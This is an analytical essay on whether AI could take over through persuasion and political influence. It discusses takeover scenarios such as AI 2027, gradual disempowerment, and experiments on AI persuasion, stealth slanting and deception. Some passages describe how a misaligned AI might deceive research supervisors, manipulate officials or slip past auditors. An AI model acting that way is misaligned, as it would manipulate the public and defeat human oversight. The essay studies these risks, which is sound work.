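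Both versions depend on automated institutions that can act without human cooperation. If a general commands human soldiers, an AI has to persuade the soldiers as well as the general. Political influence therefore matters mostly because it gets people to hand over the police, the army and the factories.

AI 2027 places humanity's last plausible chance to stop the AIs in December 2027, before the robot factories exist. People could probably still switch Agent-5 off then, but hardly anyone in power wants to. By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them. In mid-2030 the joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill most of the survivors. It already has control by then, and it kills people because they are in the way of its expansion. Force matters much earlier in the scenario, though, because fear of Chinese weapons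 persuades the Americans to automate their own.

Withdrawing from AI could be more or less disruptive. In the project's 2026 scenario, a treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI. The economy is in disarray for months but survives, partly because only 13% of that computing power had been serving outside users. The AIs help to hold the treaty together, so the scenario hardly tests whether people could withdraw against an AI's wishes.

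Governments could make withdrawal easier by keeping enough people who can do the work without AI. Christiano warns that large-scale reductions in dependence on AI might be very expensive. He adds that if people deal promptly with every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify the cost.

### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no AI tries to take it. According to the paper, markets and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, which gives workers money to spend and governments something to tax. States also need soldiers, officials and citizens who obey most laws voluntarily. Governments funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and have less reason to listen to them. If AI did most of the work,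 all governments might be in that position.

Politicians would still hold office and people would still vote, but the politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. To an outsider, this might look much like Agent-5's Washington, but every system could be doing what its owner asked, and investigators would then find no conspiracy. Firms and countries would keep handing decisions to AI because those that refused would lose to competitors that didn't.

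If Kulveit and colleagues are right, social skill matters less than the takeover stories suggest, because competition alone could produce much of the same result. Competition would also make a manipulative AI's task easier, since the AI would often be recommending what its users already had strong reasons to do.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account people mostly look on while things get worse, and every feedback loop strengthens the trend. He expects organized resistance, and points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and to recent strikes by writers over AI. He also expects the outcome to differ between the United States, Europe and China, which have very different institutions.

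This is a fair criticism of any account that treats the outcome as settled. But Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated police and surveillance could stop unrest before it had much effect. Strikes also work best while employers need the strikers. People would probably have to resist early, when the harm was still fairly small and AI was making many of them richer.

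### How much skill it would take

AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This seems right about Agent-5's persuasiveness but not about its position, because no lobbyist has ever been the best adviser to nearly everyone in government at once, or supplied so much of the evidence they used to judge him.

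*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also argues that a modest advantage in the right place would be enough. It cites Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte as counterexamples to the view that there is an efficient market for power, in which other people notice anyone who is gaining too much and push back. An AI could support many ambitious people, drop the ones who failed and wait years for a crisis. Or it might only need to win over the head of an AI company, whose products reach a huge number of people.

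The dictators are better evidence that a person can seize a state than that someone else can control that person. Germany helped Lenin return to Russia in 1917 and got the peace it wanted, but it did not gain control of him. The conservatives who helped make Hitler chancellor expected to control him, and they were badly wrong. The post suggests that AI surveillance will help future dictators control their subordinates, but the AI would still have to control the dictator.

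One reader asked what a very persuasive AI would do with power if it couldn't run civilization without humans. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots and then take over. This is a reasonable answer, but the AI would have to keep people persuaded until the robots were built.

Leaders have also always had advisers who knew more than they did and had aims of their own, and states have usually survived them. Advisers compete with one another, leaders can dismiss them, and courts, parties and newspapers push back too. This history is a strong objection to the idea that one persuasive AI among many could take control. The objection is much weaker if copies of the same AI advise the president, the opposition and the generals. Several independent AIs would help, unless they found it worthwhile to cooperate, as the American and Chinese systems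 do in the AI 2027 scenario.

*Risks from AI persuasion* estimates the chances of two kinds of AI becoming possible at least a year before AI is capable of long-term strategic planning, though its author calls the numbers "very made-up". It gives a 15% chance to an AI so persuasive that about half of people would trust it above other sources, even after a warning that it might be lying, and a 30% chance to a trusted everyday assistant. The post rates persuasion, considered separately from the usual alignment problem, as roughly ten times less of a threat than that problem.

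Linch (2026) is much more worried. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research group Forethought, argues that many of the most likely early ways for AI to take over depend on superhuman manipulation. By the essay's standard, an AI is superhuman if it is substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, even if it can't hypnotize people or make irresistible arguments.

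Linch's definition of persuasion includes changing what people expect others to do. A general who believes that all the other generals support a coup has a reason to support it too, whatever he thinks of the plan. This is close to Kokotajlo's account of conquest. It suggests that an AI might gain more from being the channel through which powerful people learn about one another than from being eloquent.

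Linch wrote most of the essay before a November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up AI research, and now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research. If automated research comes first, a misaligned AI would need less political skill at the start. It would already be doing essential work inside an AI company, and at first it would have to deceive only the people and systems supervising the research. It could improve its social skills later, as Bostrom expected.

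## How persuasive and strategic AI systems are now

Researchers can measure some of the skills that would go into Bostrom's superpowers, though they can't test for the superpowers directly. They have tested persuasion most. They know less about how well AI systems understand the people they talk to, and very little about whether a system could run a long political campaign against opponents. An AI, like a person, could be very good at persuasion but poor at strategy.

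### Persuasion in short conversations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

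The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems were more persuasive than these debaters, even though the debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
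| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

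The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when it had to write at roughly human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

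The AI's edge over experts seems to come mostly from how much it can say. This is quite different from Bostrom's social manipulation, which involves modelling people. It is still an advantage in text messages, because an AI can write quickly. Much of that advantage would presumably disappear in a meeting, because people can only listen so fast.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

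False claims can persuade people too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against. Telling the AI to say only accurate things made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

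These safeguards are encouraging as a defense against human misuse, but they depend on the system following its instructions or training as intended, and a misaligned AI might not. In the same research, later corrections reversed the effect, which would help whether the cause was human misuse or a misaligned AI.

### Petitions and donations

Changing an opinion isn't much use to a misaligned AI unless somebody acts on it. Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, each person talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity, or with a control chatbot. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

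In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 UK adults and had AI models ask them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. People counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

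The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and gained signatures mainly among people who did.

That second result fits the idea that an AI would look for allies whose aims it could serve. It may not need to convert anyone if it can find people who are already sympathetic and get them to act. But giving a signature takes little effort, and persuading someone to risk prison would be much harder.

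In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of takeover scenarios, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. The donation experiment comes closest to testing this, since the AI beat professionals at getting people to give money away. But someone who gives 20 pence to a children's charity probably doesn't feel any worse off. So the prediction hasn't been refuted, partly because researchers can't ethically try to persuade participants to give up their savings.

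### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In all these experiments, people had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI has to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built an AI assistant and paid US voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 of these people into groups for another eight weeks.

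In the stealth group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

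Lack of exposure explains only part of this gap. Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for basic income, but 40% of the stealth group still never saw it mentioned. They estimate an effect of 0.068 among people who got the message because they were in that group. So exposure accounts for roughly a factor of two, leaving a factor of about five. The messages were probably too brief. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

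### Why reach may matter more than skill

Velez and colleagues also treated their question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical yes-or-no vote. Stealth persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

Suppose an AI openly offers every user a persuasive conversation and a share *r* of them accept. The average shift across all users is 21*r* points. This equals the stealth result when

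21*r* = 1, so *r* = 1/21, or about 4.8%.

If fewer than one user in 21 accepts, stealth does better on average, even though it hardly moves anyone.

The calculation assumes that people who accept are moved as much as the paid participants were, that those who decline are unaffected, and that both kinds of persuasion last equally long. The last assumption is doubtful because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. The 1-point figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. At 3.7 points the threshold would be nearly 18%. The study's main attitude scale, which is more precise, gives a threshold of 0.034/0.36, or about one user in 11.

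Even one in 21 may be hard to reach. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli writes that when a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those targeted replied.

If every voter who replied had moved by 21 points, the average shift among the targeted voters would have been about 0.36 points. A chatbot twice as persuasive would have raised that to 0.7 points, while getting 10% of the targeted voters to talk to the original chatbot would have raised it to 2.1. The reply rate also has more room to grow, since it could rise almost sixtyfold from 1.7%, while the shift per voter could rise less than fivefold from 21 points to the maximum of 100.

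The adviser in AI 2027 doesn't have this problem, because politicians consult it for hours every day, so a smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before their main one is more relevant. They told the assistant to present social media favourably to some users and even-handedly to others, and paid everyone to discuss the topic with it. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

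Slanted answers seem to be much more persuasive when people have come to discuss the subject, though the comparison is rough because the topics differ. Even then, the effect is fairly modest, and a minister with expert staff might be harder to persuade than an ordinary user.

People may also notice covert persuasion. People in the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they used it just as much during the experiment. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch covert persuasion by giving chatbots the same prompts over time and checking whether the answers become more politicized. This should work against a chatbot that promotes the same position to everyone. It would be less likely to catch an AI that slanted its advice to a few officials and behaved normally with everyone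 else, including auditors.

### The dispute over real-world influence

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive outside the laboratory as inside it, we should see the results, and we don't. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of it, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact.

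The election result is weak evidence. AI-generated ads lack the back-and-forth that makes chatbots persuasive, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect in the other direction. The influence operations date from 2024, when models were much weaker. The 1.7% reply rate is stronger evidence because it measures how often people respond at all, a step that laboratory experiments skip.

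Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. His article *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon 2026) cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but much smaller than the low price of generating text would suggest, presumably because the campaign still has to find people who will listen.

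Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional in overall persuasive ability, which includes relationship-building, mass persuasion and deception as well as argument. Linch reaches this estimate, with moderate uncertainty, by giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the lab experiments.

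However, Linch also cites an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts reportedly did better than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. The experiment was widely criticized as unethical, but Linch considers it more realistic for this reason, since an AI attempting a takeover wouldn't follow research ethics either.

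In a later essay, Linch argues that AI is reasonably likely to exceed the best human persuaders in the near future. Tadepalli's evidence doesn't rule this out, because it is mostly about strangers who can ignore a message. Limited attention protects them much better than it protects people who already ask an AI for advice at work.

### Understanding people

An AI that wins arguments by producing more facts may not understand the other person well. Simon describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political topics with 19 language models. Tailoring the arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. This is some evidence against the idea that current systems persuade through a close understanding of the individual. But age and party give only a rough picture of a person, and an assistant that had handled someone's correspondence for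 a year would know far more about them.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two years of work and dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. AISI also reports that a model used social engineering, a form of deception, on a real person during the institute's own testing that summer.

Anna Gausen of AISI separates influence into persuasion, deception and relationship-seeking. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) reported that AI systems beat humans at deception, and that people grew most attached to AI that was only moderately relationship-seeking. Over time, people wanted more AI companionship but enjoyed it less.

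Users' attachment to an AI matters to the takeover argument because people tend to trust those they feel close to. But it doesn't show that the AI understands anyone, because a developer could find the most effective level of friendliness by trial and error and use it with every user. A better test of understanding would be whether an AI can predict what a particular official will do, whom they trust and what would change their mind.

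### Strategy

Toby Shevlane and colleagues, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), list political strategy as a dangerous capability separate from persuasion. They define it as the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence, including in situations with many actors and a rich social context. They suggest that a model with this capability might do well in forecasting competitions about global affairs.

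Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Even if they are wrong, a good forecaster is not necessarily a good strategist. A forecaster only has to predict the result of an election, while a strategist has to try to influence it against opponents who react.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

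Several years ago, Cicero showed that a machine could negotiate with people while planning against them, even with a language model far weaker than today's. But it combined that model with a planning program built specifically for Diplomacy, a game with fixed rules, a visible board and a clear winner. In politics, people disagree about what the rules allow, new actors can join at any time, and a plan may take years to succeed or fail.

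The persuasion experiments involve very little strategy. In the second petition experiment, one version of the AI could choose and combine tactics as it went along. This version raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single tactic. A conversation of a few minutes probably leaves little room for planning.

The basic income experiment lasted longer, but the assistant had no long-term plan. Its instructions were to make a brief argument when an opening appeared, at most once per conversation. It couldn't spend the first month earning trust on other subjects, or decide to put more effort into persuading a well-connected user than others.

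A proper test would let an AI choose its own targets and allies over many months while capable people, with AI systems of their own, tried to stop it. Researchers could hardly run that test on a real government. They could run it on a simulated one, but would have to show that the simulated officials behaved like real ones.
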